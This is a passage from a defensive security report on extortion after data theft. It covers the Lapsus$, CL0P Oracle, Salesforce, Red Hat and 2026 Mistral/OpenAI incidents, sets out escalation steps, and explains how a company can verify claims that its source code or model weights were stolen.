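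Microsoft gave a more useful description of its breach on 22 March. It wrote that Lapsus$ had claimed that week to have taken parts of its source code, and that the intruders had used a single compromised account. Microsoft's staff were already investigating that account because of threat intelligence (information about attackers gathered from other incidents and sources). The public claim made them act faster, and they cut the intruders off mid-operation.

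The Cyber Safety Review Board also reports that attackers lost their access in at least one case by announcing it too early. This is weak confirmation, since the Board cites only Microsoft's own post and an article on KrebsOnSecurity. The story is still plausible, because investigators sometimes leave a suspicious account open while they work out what the intruder is after, and a public claim of stolen source code answers that question. Microsoft also had little reason to invent the boast, since it gave the thieves some of the credit for its quick response. The group still took about 37 gigabytes of code from more than 250 projects. Microsoft did not say how much more it would have lost, so we can't measure how much the boast limited the theft.

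In the other cases, the attackers had already taken the data before anyone announced the theft. At Microsoft, the announcement came while the attackers were still copying, and it helped even though the company was already suspicious. Anyone who sees a claim like this should therefore close the account or connection it points to before checking whether the claim is true.

According to the prosecution, an intruder got into Rockstar Games, which makes the Grand Theft Auto series, on 16 September 2022 by posing as a worker who had lost a password. The next day, he downloaded source code and videos of an unreleased game, leaked some of them and publicised the leak on a fan forum. He then used the company's internal Slack chat to threaten to release the source code unless Rockstar contacted him. The company had shut him out by 19 September. The demand came after the leak, so it was probably not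 the first sign of the theft, but the leak itself may have been.

The table uses the same grading for these cases as for the earlier ones. The attacker's date is the date of the first claim or demand that became public.

| Case | Theft or intrusion | Company knew | Attacker spoke | Demand as first sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, the intrusion | 15 February 2022 | 23 February 2022 | 26 February 2022 | Contradicted |
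| Nvidia, the copying of code | No date given | By 1 March 2022 | 26 February 2022 | Not known |
| Samsung | No date given | By 7 March 2022 | By 4 March 2022 | Not known |
| Microsoft, the compromised account | No date given | Before the public claim | By 22 March 2022 | Contradicted |
| Rockstar Games | 16 September 2022 | By 19 September 2022 | 17 September 2022 | Not known |
| Reddit | February 2023 | 5 February 2023 | June 2023 | Contradicted |

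The grade for the Nvidia intrusion would change if a private demand from before 23 February came to light.

### Motives and the court case

Lapsus$ said it only wanted money. The researchers who spoke to the Cyber Safety Review Board were less sure, and suggested notoriety, amusement and, in some attacks, political conviction as motives. The FBI told the Board it had found no evidence that anyone had paid Lapsus$ a ransom, though it could not rule out secret payments. Other experts said some victims had paid. Microsoft found that the group sometimes leaked data without making any demand. Thieves who want attention are more likely than spies to reveal themselves, but they may do it by publishing the files, which leaves the victim nothing to negotiate over.

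On 24 January 2022, three weeks before the Nvidia intrusion, British police arrested one of the group's leading members, Arion Kurtaj, over attacks on the phone company BT. Kurtaj was then a teenager living with his family in Oxfordshire, and police seized his phones and laptops. They arrested him again on 30 March, the date of the last message that researchers saw on the group's public Telegram channel. While on bail and banned from having a smartphone, he attacked Uber, the finance company Revolut and Rockstar. Police arrested him a third time on 22 September, in a budget hotel where they had housed him for his own safety, and found an iPhone.

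The judge found Kurtaj unfit to stand trial after three psychiatrists assessed him. The jury at Southwark Crown Court therefore had to decide only whether he had committed the acts, not whether he was guilty of a crime (LBC, *Jury finds teenager responsible for computer hacking spree*, 2023). On 23 August 2023, it found that he had committed all of them, including those in the charges over Nvidia. It convicted a 17-year-old co-defendant on three counts and acquitted him on two others. The court sent Kurtaj to hospital under an order with special restrictions.

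## Where demands and listings appear, and who needs to see them

Lapsus$ made its demands of Nvidia in public, but many attackers write to the victim privately before going public, so the same demand may arrive several times by different routes. The victim learns of the theft only if someone who sees the demand takes it seriously and knows whom to tell.

### From a note on a machine to a reporter's question

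A ransomware note is hard to miss on a laptop, but it may go unnoticed for days on a server that staff rarely log in to. A technician in a hurry may also erase the note by wiping the machine. The IT help desk should be responsible for these notes and copy each one before repairing anything.

If the attacker only copied data, the first message is more likely to be an email, which a spam filter may stop. *Oracle E-Business Suite Zero-Day Exploited in Widespread Extortion Campaign* (Ukhanov, Stark and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers targeting users of Oracle's business software in 2025 avoided the filters by writing from hundreds, perhaps thousands, of hijacked accounts at unrelated organisations. The attackers wrote to executives, who can rarely tell whether a claim about a particular server is true. In *Many Ransom Emails Sent Already*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler told recipients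 to coordinate with their security and IT teams. The security team should be responsible for handling these emails and be able to search every mailbox for further copies.

A demand can also arrive in a mailbox that nobody reads. In autumn 2025, a group called the Crimson Collective stole files from Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses. The group said it had tried to send its demand and received only an automatic reply with instructions to submit a vulnerability report, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers claim to have plundered Red Hat's GitLab repos*. Someone who can recognize a demand therefore needs to check the inbox for vulnerability reports every day.

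Some attackers make their demands by phone. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes extortionists who called or emailed employees of companies that had lost customer data and demanded bitcoin within 72 hours. The thieves had got in by phoning employees and posing as IT support, so an employee who has learned to distrust such calls may hang up on the extortionist. If the call comes on a Friday evening, the deadline leaves the company one working day. Anyone who takes such a call should write down the time, the number and the caller's words, and then call the security team's duty officer, who handles the matter from then on.

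An intruder may post chat messages inside the company's own system, as happened at Rockstar. Administrators should save these messages before the intruder can delete them. Intruders may also post on a public channel that nobody at the company follows. The Crimson Collective opened its Telegram channel on 24 September 2025 and announced the Red Hat theft there on 1 October. *Threat Collective Touts Red Hat Breach* (2025) reported a day later that the channel had 393 subscribers.

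Sellers on criminal forums are addressing buyers and have no need to tell the victim. Some give only the victim's industry and size, so a company that reads the post may not recognise itself. Others name the company, as happened to Mistral AI in 2026. Whoever handles threat intelligence, in-house or under contract, should be responsible for monitoring forums, public chat channels and leak sites.

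Leak-site listings tend to appear well after the extortion demand. The CL0P gang had not updated its leak site since July when the Oracle emails went out, Cybersecurity Dive reported, so anyone who checked the site to verify the emails would have found nothing about the campaign. Ukhanov and colleagues had seen none of the campaign's victims there by 9 October. Harvard University had appeared there by 16 October, according to ThaiCERT's *Harvard University Hit by Cl0p Ransomware Attack on Oracle E-Business Suite* (2025).

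A journalist who follows these channels may ask the company about a claim before its own security team has seen it. The press office should forward the question to the security team before drafting a reply, and ask the reporter for a copy of the original post, because claims change as people repeat them. The Crimson Collective claimed to have copied 28,000 repositories, but 404 Media's *Red Hat Investigating Breach Impacting as Many as 28,000 Customers* applied that number to customers. Early reports also said the repositories were on GitHub, when they were on Red Hat's own GitLab server. A security team that searched its GitHub logs because of those reports would have found nothing, and might have wrongly concluded that the claim was false.

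### The Oracle campaign: an email after 51 days

Companies use Oracle's E-Business Suite to run their finances, purchasing and personnel records. In summer 2025, attackers found a flaw in it that Oracle had not yet patched. The first known exploitation was on 9 August, a date CrowdStrike also gives. Extortion emails under the CL0P name began 51 days later, on 29 September. By waiting, the attackers could steal from many organisations before any of them raised the alarm.

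The emails did not specify a sum. The senders offered to prove the theft by supplying any three files or rows of data the victim chose, according to CyberScoop, and several victims received genuine lists of their files. The contact addresses matched those on CL0P's leak site.

Even so, the claim looked doubtful at first. ITPro's *Google warns executives are being targeted for extortion with leaked Oracle data* reported that Google's analysts said they could not yet substantiate it, and some early coverage suggested a bluff. On 2 October, Oracle told its employees that the attackers had used flaws it had patched in July, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Investigating Hacks of Customers' E-Business Suite* (2025). Oracle issued an emergency patch for a new flaw two days later, but in the meantime a customer that had installed the July patches had good reason to dismiss the email.

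UCSF IT, the computing department of the University of California, San Francisco, told staff that these emailed threats were genuine, but that scam extortion emails are common and usually fake. A company that decides a demand is a bluff should therefore keep it on file and reassess it if the supplier changes its account of events.

The Washington Post breach is the clearest case of a demand as the first sign. The newspaper's *Notice of Data Security Incident/Breach* says that "a bad actor" contacted it, and that it then investigated and found that someone had taken data between 10 July and 22 August. CyberScoop, citing the newspaper's filing in Maine, dates the contact to 29 September, which is 38 days after the last theft and 81 days after the first. The 38-day figure is safer, because Google's analysts saw suspicious traffic on 10 July but could not establish that it was an attack, and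 the earliest exploitation they could confirm came a month later. Another notice from the newspaper puts the contact in October, which would add at least two days to both figures.

The University of Phoenix found out later still. *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2025), a letter to Iowa's attorney general from the university's lawyers, Constangy, Brooks, Smith & Prophete, says that the copying took place between 13 and 22 August and that the university learned of a possible incident on 21 November. CL0P had named the university as a victim the day before, according to SecurityWeek's *3.5 Million Affected by University of Phoenix Data Breach*. That was 90 days after the copying ended.

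The letter does not say what alerted the university. TechRadar's *University of Phoenix data breach may have hit over 3.5 million victims* says the university knew of no breach until CL0P's claim prompted an investigation. The dates are consistent with that account, but it is weaker evidence than the Post's own admission. There may also have been an earlier email that did not reach the right people.

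The university, like any user of the software, could have checked for the intrusion without waiting for a demand or a listing. Oracle's emergency patch had been available for 48 days when the listing appeared, and on 9 October Ukhanov and colleagues had published the traces to look for, including malicious templates that the attackers stored in the software's own database. Working out what the attackers had copied was harder, and Coveware found that victims of this campaign generally lacked the evidence to do it.

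### The Salesforce thefts: a different name on the demand

In 2025, thieves whom Google's analysts track as UNC6040 targeted companies that keep their customer records in Salesforce's online software. They phoned employees and got them to connect a doctored data-export program to the company's Salesforce account. The extortion demands, signed ShinyHunters, sometimes came several months after the theft, and the analysts think UNC6040 may have taken on a partner to turn the data into money.

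The extortionists' own site allows a rough estimate of the gap, which Google's analysts do not give in days. Around the start of October, a group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters opened a leak site with entries for more than three dozen companies. According to Krebs on Security (2025), each entry gave a date for the theft, ranging from May to September. If the dates are right, a company robbed in May appeared on the site about 120 to 155 days later, though it may have received a private demand before then.

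For some victims, the demand cannot have been the first sign. Google lost business contact details from one of its own Salesforce accounts in June, but says the thief had only a short time before losing access. At another company, the thief had copied about 10% of the data when the victim noticed and shut the connection. Chanel and Pandora disclosed thefts linked to the campaign in early August, two months before the site opened (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Among Victims in Ongoing Salesforce Data Theft Campaign*). It is not known how most of the companies on the site found out about the thefts.

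### When the named victim does not own the data

On its site, Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters also demanded payment from Salesforce itself over data that belonged to Salesforce's customers. The group promised to drop its demands on all of those customers if Salesforce paid: "Nobody else will have to pay us, if you pay, Salesforce, Inc." The customers listed below this demand included Toyota, FedEx and UPS. Salesforce told its customers that it would not negotiate or pay. The customers had no part in that decision, although the group was threatening to publish their records if nobody paid by 10 October.

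The Red Hat theft exposed customers in a different way, through a server belonging to the company's consulting arm. The server held project specifications, example code and internal messages about customers' projects, according to Red Hat's *Security update*. Besides the 28,000 repositories, the Crimson Collective claimed to have about 800 customer engagement reports, in which consultants describe a client's network and systems. It posted a list of these reports with names such as Bank of America, T-Mobile and a US Navy research centre. The group also said it had found working credentials in the files and used them to enter some customers' systems. Red Hat's statement neither confirms nor denies this.

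On 5 October, Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed the Red Hat breach on its own site. Computing's *ShinyHunters joins Crimson Collective in coordinated extortion effort against Red Hat* reported that samples of customer reports were appearing there, and Help Net Security described them as apparently legitimate. A Red Hat customer watching only the original Telegram channel could have missed the samples.

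Nissan was one of the customers affected. Red Hat had been building a system for the carmaker's dealerships, and the stolen files included details of about 21,000 people who had bought or serviced cars in Fukuoka. Nissan said in a notice, quoted in translation in BetaNews' *Nissan confirms customer data was involved in Red Hat security breach*, that Red Hat detected the intruder on 26 September and told Nissan on 3 October. The claim had been public for two days by then.

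Red Hat therefore knew of the intrusion five days before the public claim. But the date of the group's private message, which drew an automatic reply, is unknown. If the message reached a Red Hat mailbox before 26 September, it was the earliest evidence of the theft.

| Case | Theft or intrusion | Company knew | Attacker spoke | Demand or listing as first sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | 10 July to 22 August 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | Shown |
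| University of Phoenix | 13 to 22 August 2025 | 21 November 2025 | 20 November 2025 | Shown |
| Google, Salesforce account | June 2025 | During the theft | No demand reported | Contradicted |
| Most companies on the Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters site | May to September 2025, by the group's account | No date given | By early October 2025 | Not known |
| Red Hat, public claim | September 2025 | 26 September 2025 | 1 October 2025 | Contradicted |
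| Red Hat, private message | September 2025 | 26 September 2025 | No date given | Not known |
| Nissan, data held by Red Hat | September 2025 | 3 October 2025, from Red Hat | 1 October 2025, about Red Hat | Contradicted |

### What a company that rents computing should watch for

A company that trains models on rented processors may have files with a cloud provider, a code host and several contractors, and the consultants who set up its machines may keep a description of them. The Crimson Collective said the files it stole included plans for installing clusters, which are groups of machines that work as one. Such plans could describe an AI developer's cluster even if no headline named the developer.

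The obvious search terms are the company's own name, its subsidiaries, its former names and its web domains. Its suppliers' names matter as much, because a listing may mention only the supplier. Searching for suppliers can also give early warning of a flaw. For example, someone posted a working attack on Oracle's software in a Telegram group on 3 October, the day before the emergency patch came out.

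This requires an up-to-date list of suppliers. FINRA, which supervises US brokerage firms, uses a questionnaire to keep one for its members. After the Red Hat theft, FINRA contacted the firms that had reported a link with Red Hat Consulting, according to its *Cybersecurity Alert*. A company that keeps its own list can tell within minutes whether a leak-site listing concerns it.

Project names are the third thing to watch for. A thief who has copied a contractor's disk may not know whose files they are, but the sample posted as proof will show the names of folders, repositories and perhaps an unreleased model. Distinctive repository names make the best search terms, since a model named after a bird or a river will produce false alarms every day. Giving a monitoring firm a list of secret projects creates another copy that could be stolen, so the most sensitive names are better kept in-house,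 where staff can check them against any sample that turns up.

Suppliers still have a duty to notify their customers. Nissan learned from Oracle that thieves had taken personnel records from users of PeopleSoft, another Oracle product. Fireworks AI sent notices to its own customers in 2026. A contract can require the supplier to report, within a set number of hours, any demand that mentions the customer's data, even before it confirms the theft.

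### How monitoring works and what it misses

A monitoring service keeps a list of leak sites, forums and chat channels. Its software visits them at intervals, saves copies of the pages and searches them for the client's terms. An analyst checks the matches before sending an alert. To read closed forums, analysts have to maintain accounts under assumed names. The service can alert the client quickly when a claim is public, as the notice about Red Hat was.

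While a victim and an attacker negotiate in private, the monitoring service has nothing to find. In the Oracle campaign, this period lasted at least ten days from the first emails, and 52 days passed before the University of Phoenix was listed. The service also misses many of the victims who pay. Victims paid in about 25% of Coveware's data-theft extortion cases in the last quarter of 2025. If a supplier pays, a customer whose files were in the stolen data may never hear of the theft unless the supplier reports it.

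Posts can also disappear before anyone reads them. The Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters site was already offline when Krebs on Security described it, about a week after it opened. A monitoring service that checks a site once a day and saves no copies would have little to show its client.

Sales between criminals are even harder to see, because the buyer and seller can settle everything in direct messages. Coveware says thieves often resell stolen data, even after the victim has paid. A monitoring service may see the opening offer, if there is one, but not who bought the files.

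Extortion groups also change their names. SecurityWeek's *Vishing Extortion Group UNC6671 Rebrands After Making Millions* reports that a group that began 2026 as BlackFile later used four more names. The group borrowed the ShinyHunters name at least once to seem more credible, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. A service that tracks only well-known sites will miss the newest ones, and the name on a demand is poor evidence of who sent it.

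Monitoring that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a company's files are safe. It is still useful for companies whose data is held by many suppliers, because they may not receive a demand themselves.

### Intake and escalation

Grafana Labs' security team did not see the demand for a whole night. A company can shorten such a delay with little effort by deciding in advance who receives these messages. It also has to protect the people who handle them. In October 2025, Krebs on Security received a threatening message signed with the ShinyHunters name. Its link to a page of supposed demands led to malware disguised as a screenshot. Employees at Mandiant and other security firms received similar messages.

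1. Give all staff one address and one phone number for reporting threats, and have someone answer both at night and at weekends. Include reception, executives' assistants, the press office and whoever reads vulnerability reports.
2. Save the original message with its technical headers, or a screenshot of the post with the time and time zone. Do not reply, and open links and attachments only on an isolated machine.
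3. Record when the attacker sent the message, when anyone at the company first saw it, and when the theft supposedly happened.
4. Search all mailboxes, including spam folders, for earlier copies. A deadline may already be running.
5. Pass the message to the head of security within an hour, even if it looks like a bluff. That person decides which accounts or connections to close while the checking goes on.
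6. Work out whose data the message describes. Call any supplier it names on a number already on file, and warn customers' security contacts if the data may be theirs.
7. Bring in the company's lawyer and one executive with authority to decide, and tell them the deadline.
8. If the team dismisses the claim, write down why, and reopen it when a supplier announces a flaw or a new sample appears.

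## Checking a claim to hold stolen source code

A claim to hold stolen source code often comes with little evidence. In May 2026, the group TeamPCP offered what it said were about 450 private repositories from the French AI developer Mistral AI. Its post gave 24 archive names and a price but no files to download, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*. Unlike buyers and reporters, the company named in such a post still has the originals. It can compare whatever the seller shows with its own repositories and logs, starting with the evidence most likely to disappear.

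### Saving the logs

Whoever received the message should already have saved it. Saving the logs is now more urgent, because most systems delete old entries automatically. The security team should turn off that deletion and export records of logins, build machines and outbound network traffic, as well as the code host's audit log, which shows which account or token copied which repository. The company should also ask the code host, the cloud provider and contractors the same day to keep their own logs.

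Some code hosts keep records of copying for only a week or so unless the customer exports them. Even with the common 90-day retention period, the University of Phoenix would have had almost nothing to search by the time CL0P listed it. Before searching, the team should note the date of the oldest entry in each log. If the theft supposedly happened before that date, finding nothing does not rule it out, and the team may never learn whether it happened.

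### Comparing names and files

The team can then compare the seller's list with the company's repositories, including any that staff have since renamed, archived or deleted. If several hundred names match, somebody has seen an index of the repositories, but they may not have copied the contents, because a few screenshots of the code host's index page would give the same list.

Some names are also easy to guess. Mistral has public projects called mistral-inference, mistral-finetune and mistral-common, and a forger could have produced three of the names in TeamPCP's post by adding "-internal" to each. Another listed name, xformers, belongs to an open-source library from Meta. "pfizer-rfp-2025" and "piper-segmentation" would have been much harder to invent. The team should search the web, the company's published packages and earlier leaks for each unusual name. If a name has never appeared in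 public, the seller probably got it from inside the company, or from a supplier or former employee who had a copy.

File contents are much better evidence than names. Most developers track their code with a program called Git, which saves each change as a commit with an ID computed from the files, the message and the IDs of the commits before it. A forger cannot in practice produce a different commit with the same ID. Commit IDs also appear in build logs and error reports, so quoting one proves little. But a seller who shows the files and history behind a private commit ID has real code from that repository. This check matters more now that anyone can use a language model to write a plausible training script in a few minutes. A match still doesn't show how many other repositories the seller has.

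### Dating the copy

The newest commit in the sample gives the earliest date the thief could have finished copying that repository. If the seller shows a complete repository, the first commit missing from it gives the latest date.

Suppose the newest commit in the stolen copy reached the company's server at 10:00 on Tuesday, and the next commit, which the copy lacks, arrived at 16:00. The thief copied the repository between those times. The same comparison for another repository might give a window from 13:00 to 18:00. If the thief took both in one quick session, that session fell between 13:00 and 16:00. With hundreds of busy repositories, the team may narrow the window to minutes. If two windows don't overlap, such as when one closes at noon and another opens at 15:00, the thief either copied for at least three hours or came back.

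The team should take these times from the server's records. The date inside a commit comes from the programmer's computer, and anyone can change it. Programmers also keep commits on their laptops for days before uploading them.

A recent commit in the sample is strong evidence of a recent theft, because nobody can copy a commit before it exists. If the sample has only old commits, that is weak evidence of an old theft, since a seller can hold back recent files to make the theft look older.

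### Looking up exposed keys

Stolen code often contains passwords, tokens and keys that programmers left there by mistake. The team should look each one up in the system that issued it rather than log in with it, which would add a confusing entry to the logs. The issuing system usually records when the key was created, whether it still works, and when and from where someone last used it. The team should save this record and then revoke the key, even if the rest of the claim looks false. If a key opens a customer's or supplier's system, the company should tell the owner rather than test the key, since testing it without permission may be illegal.

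A working key means the company is still exposed. It doesn't prove that the seller copied a repository, because the malware in the TanStack campaign collected credentials from many places on developers' machines. A key that no longer works proves even less, since staff may have replaced it after the theft. In both cases, the key's creation date is the earliest the seller could have obtained it.

### Comparing size and traffic

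TeamPCP claimed to have about 5 gigabytes of data from 450 Mistral repositories, an average of roughly 11 megabytes each. That size is plausible for source code but far too small for a large model's weights, and claims to hold weights need separate tests. At 100 megabits per second, an intruder could download all 5 gigabytes in about seven minutes, so a company can't dismiss such a claim just because the intruder's access was brief.

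The claimed size will rarely match the company's own figure, because compression shrinks code a great deal and a copy without its history may be a small fraction of the full repository. A twofold or threefold difference therefore means little on its own.

Outbound traffic is a good check only if the code is stored on the company's own server. If an outside host stores it, a thief with a stolen token can download everything directly from that host, and the company's firewall will have no record of it. Investigators can instead check the host's audit log, where an automation account that normally copies ten repositories a day will stand out if it suddenly copies 450.

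GitHub could check TeamPCP's claim to have its internal code against its own count of accessed repositories. According to Jacobs in *Hackers breach GitHub and access 3,800 internal repositories now listed for sale*, GitHub found that about 3,800 repositories had been accessed, while the group claimed closer to 4,000. GitHub's count confirmed nearly all of the claimed number, and the excess of about 5% could be rounding. However, access to a repository doesn't prove that the group kept a usable copy.

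| Result | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The list matches real repositories | Somebody has seen their names | Whether anyone copied the contents |
| The list has names that never appeared in public | It probably came from inside the company or a supplier | When, and from whom |
| Files match a private commit ID | The seller has real code from that repository | How much else the seller has |
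| The newest commit has a known upload time | The copying ended after that time | Whether the seller is hiding newer files |
| A key in the sample still works | The company is still exposed | Whether anyone used the key, and where it leaked |
| Logs show one account copying hundreds of repositories | When the copying happened and through which account | Whether this seller is the thief |
| Logs show no unusual copying | Nothing visible happened in the systems and period they cover | Anything earlier or elsewhere |

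### Mistral AI in May 2026

The theft at Mistral began with the same poisoned TanStack libraries that affected Grafana Labs. Attackers published them between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*. A self-spreading program called Mini Shai-Hulud then used the credentials it collected to poison other developers' packages.

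At 22:45 the same evening, poisoned versions of Mistral's software development kit, the library that customers install to use its models, appeared on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. They stayed there for 188 minutes, according to Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI*. Mistral AI explained in its advisory MAI-2026-002, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), that the malicious code in the npm versions could not run because it depended on a missing file. A poisoned Python version, uploaded after midnight, did run and collected credentials from the Linux machines of anyone who used it.

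Mistral published the advisory on 12 May, recorded the incident as mitigated on the morning of 13 May and closed its investigation on 14 May. It had found an affected developer device and "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure". The advisory lists the dangerous package versions and explains how to find and remove them. It contains nothing about copied repositories or a seller.

TeamPCP's offer appeared within days of the attack. The group wanted $25,000 for repositories that it said came from two Mistral accounts and contained code for training, fine-tuning, testing and delivering models. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group promised to sell to only one buyer, was open to other offers, and invited Mistral to buy. If nobody bought the files within a week, the group would release them for free. Clubic expected that deadline to expire around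 19 or 20 May, which would put the post on 12 or 13 May. CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ*, a Russian report based on BleepingComputer's, adds that TeamPCP offered to delete the data if Mistral paid.

Mistral told reporters more than it had put in the advisory. A spokesperson acknowledged that intruders had temporarily compromised a code-management system on 12 May, but said they had reached only non-critical repositories. Mistral also told BleepingComputer that the affected data was not part of its core code and the attack had not reached its hosted services, user data, or research and testing environments.

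The advisory and the press statements can both be accurate. If an outside host stores Mistral's repositories, the company may not count them as part of its "global infrastructure". The advisory was also written for developers who had installed the packages, and they mainly needed the version numbers. But a customer who read only the advisory would have concluded that the attack had reached only one developer's machine.

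The wording also changed. The copy of the npm notice in GitLab's advisory database, *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026), dated 18 May, still has an earlier version, in which Mistral had "no indication that Mistral infrastructure was compromised". "No impact" is stronger than "no indication" because it presents the absence of damage as a finding, but the added word "global" narrows the claim. Anyone relying on a company's advisory to judge a listing should check which version they are reading and which systems it leaves out.

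### What Mistral could have learned from the listing

Mistral already knew about the break-in when TeamPCP offered the code, since it had been dealing with the poisoned packages since 12 May. It is less clear whether Mistral knew that code had been copied. Anyone investigating stolen developer credentials would normally check which repositories the credentials opened, and Mistral had about a day to do that before the post. But 12 May is the date the spokesperson gave for the compromise, and Mistral may have discovered it later. The company also said nothing publicly about its repositories until TeamPCP had advertised them.

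The attackers had at most about 38 hours to copy the code, if they got in no earlier than the TanStack poisoning and lost access when Mistral recorded the incident as mitigated. Clubic reports that TeamPCP told the French site French Breaches it had to hurry to copy the repositories before Mistral noticed and revoked the keys. That account is believable because a few minutes would have been enough, but the group also had a strong motive to make its goods sound genuine.

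Mistral may have received better evidence than the public did. According to its spokesperson, the attackers passed on an extract from a repository that they presented as compromised. It contained code for managing customers, subscriptions, billing figures and data exports. Clubic does not say who received the extract. If the code matched Mistral's own, it would show that the group had some of the company's private code, but not that it had training code, because none of the functions Clubic lists relates to training a model. The word "non-critical" is also ambiguous, since code that a research team can do without may still matter to the customers whose bills it handles.

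The list of names was useful even if Mistral already knew about the copying. It gave the company a first set of repositories to search for keys and pointed to a customer it might need to contact. "RFP" usually stands for "request for proposal", so the Pfizer archive may hold commercial documents. Clubic stresses that nothing suggests a breach at Pfizer itself.

MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues hacking groups and their methods, lists Mistral among the companies whose source code TeamPCP stole. The catalogue is based on published reports, and this entry cites a single reference, so it adds little to Mistral's own admission. Readers can easily mistake an entry like this for a second confirmation when it repeats the first.

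### A second offer in September

On 16 September, someone again offered Mistral's source code for sale. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that Mistral found no evidence of a new breach and that at least four of the repository names matched the May material. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) dates the post to 17 September and reports that the company denied any intrusion into its systems.

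The four names would match if TeamPCP's files were on sale again, but the match doesn't prove that they are. Many of the names would also match if a thief had broken in a second time, because companies rarely rename their repositories. A fraudster with no files could have copied the names from the press, since Hackread had printed all 24 in May.

The dates of the files are a better test. As Amir explains, only files or working credentials from after 12 May would point to a second theft. Mistral finished containing the incident on the morning of 13 May, so a file from a few hours after midnight that day could still belong to the first theft. A commit from June or July could belong to it only if the original intruder had kept access that Mistral missed. Such a commit could also have come from a contractor's copy, without a new intrusion at Mistral.

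A credential's creation date matters as well as whether it works. If Mistral created a key in July and the seller had it in September, somebody stole it after the May incident. If Mistral created the key in April and it still worked in September, that would mean Mistral missed it when replacing its keys, as Grafana Labs missed one token. The seller could have had the key since May, and the May thieves might have been able to use it to return.

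The date test can't rule out a second theft when a seller shows only old files, because the seller may be holding back newer ones. Mistral's logs could rule one out, but only for the period they cover. The September post came 127 days after 12 May. If Mistral kept logs for 90 days, they would have reached back only to 18 June and missed the five weeks after the first theft. Mistral might then have found no trace of a second theft in those weeks.

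Resale still seems the most likely explanation. TeamPCP had promised in May to give the files away if nobody bought them, and anyone who obtained a copy then could have advertised it in September. A buyer could also have resold the files despite the promise of exclusivity, or TeamPCP could have broken that promise itself. Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026) reports that Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, in Western Australia on 26 August and charged them over their alleged roles as principal members of the group. *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026), from CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU institutions' networks, also records the arrests. Because the arrests came three weeks before the second offer, an associate or an unrelated reseller may have made that offer.

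### OpenAI in the same campaign

The TanStack attack also affected OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published on 13 May, describes malware on two employees' devices and unauthorised access to a small number of the internal repositories those employees could open. OpenAI said the attackers took only "limited credential material" from these repositories, and no other information or code. An outside forensics firm helped investigate.

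This statement covers whether any code was taken, which Mistral's advisory did not. It is a bold claim to make two days after the attack, because showing that an intruder with access to a repository took only the credentials requires a complete record of what left each machine and of every copy made through the code host. OpenAI doesn't describe the records it used. If somebody later offers OpenAI's code and a sample matches a private commit from before 13 May, the company will have to explain whether its statement was wrong or the code leaked some other way.

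OpenAI says it acted once it had identified malicious activity, but doesn't say how it noticed the attack. Its statement mentions no demand or listing, though one could have come later. The statement therefore doesn't establish whether the attackers tried to sell anything from OpenAI or had anything worth selling.

The affected repositories contained code-signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, macOS and iOS apps, the same kind of credential stolen from Nvidia. OpenAI replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June, when it planned to revoke the old certificate. It waited because immediate revocation could have stopped people from installing genuine apps or opening them for the first time. Meanwhile, it worked with platform providers to block approval of new Mac software signed with the old certificate. OpenAI reported no sign that anyone had misused the certificates.

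| Case | Theft or intrusion | Company knew | Attacker spoke | Demand or listing as first sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI, the intrusion | 11 to 12 May 2026 | By 12 May 2026 | About 12 or 13 May 2026 | Contradicted |
| Mistral AI, the copying of code | 12 May 2026 | No date given | About 12 or 13 May 2026 | Not known |
| OpenAI, the intrusion | May 2026 | By 13 May 2026 | No demand reported | Not known |

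The table omits the September offer because there is no evidence of a second theft that it could have been the first sign of.

### The cost of getting it wrong

A company that dismisses a true claim gives the thief more time to use stolen keys. Its logs keep expiring, so a later investigation has less evidence. The company also doesn't warn customers who appear in the files, and it may miss a legal deadline for reporting the breach.

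Confirming a false claim causes other problems. The company may alarm its customers, needlessly replace certificates on every user's computer, and take its engineers away from a real intrusion elsewhere. Any confirmation also helps the seller, because buyers have no originals to compare the files with. After Mistral's comments in May, a buyer could be fairly confident that TeamPCP had taken something real, although the company had also described it as unimportant. If Mistral had confirmed the September offer as a new theft based on four familiar names, it would have let the seller charge the price of newly stolen files for old ones.

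The team can avoid much of this by separating its internal response from the company's public statements. Replacing exposed keys costs far less than letting a thief use them. If replacement costs $20,000 in staff time and a misused key would cost $1 million, it makes sense to replace the key once the chance that the thief has it and would use it is above 2%. These sums are only an illustration, but few companies will need to be close to certain of a theft before replacing their keys.

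A public statement needs stronger evidence, and it can be limited to what the company has checked. On 19 May, after TeamPCP advertised GitHub's code, GitHub said it was investigating unauthorised access to its internal repositories. According to The Hacker News, GitHub said it had "no evidence of impact to customer information" stored outside those repositories. It promised to notify customers if that changed. GitHub did not confirm the seller's description of the files or call the claim false.

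A denial should be just as specific. "We found no unusual copying in our code host's logs between 18 June and 16 September" is less reassuring than "we were not hacked", but the company won't have to retract it if a file from May or early June turns up. Internally, the team should record which repositories, keys and logs it checked and how far back each log went. If another sample appears, the team can start with what it couldn't check the first time.

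## Checking a claim to hold model weights

A file of model weights contains only numbers, billions of them, without the names and comments that a programmer may recognise in source code. As with code, the developer can compare the file with the original, and even a small part of it can be enough to establish within minutes whether the weights are genuine. Claimants often start with weaker evidence. The table ranks what they might show, from weakest to strongest.

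| Evidence | How someone without the weights could produce it |
|---|---|
| Answers from the model | With an ordinary account, or a second model trained on the first one's answers |
| A list of files and sizes | By seeing a storage folder without being able to read the files |
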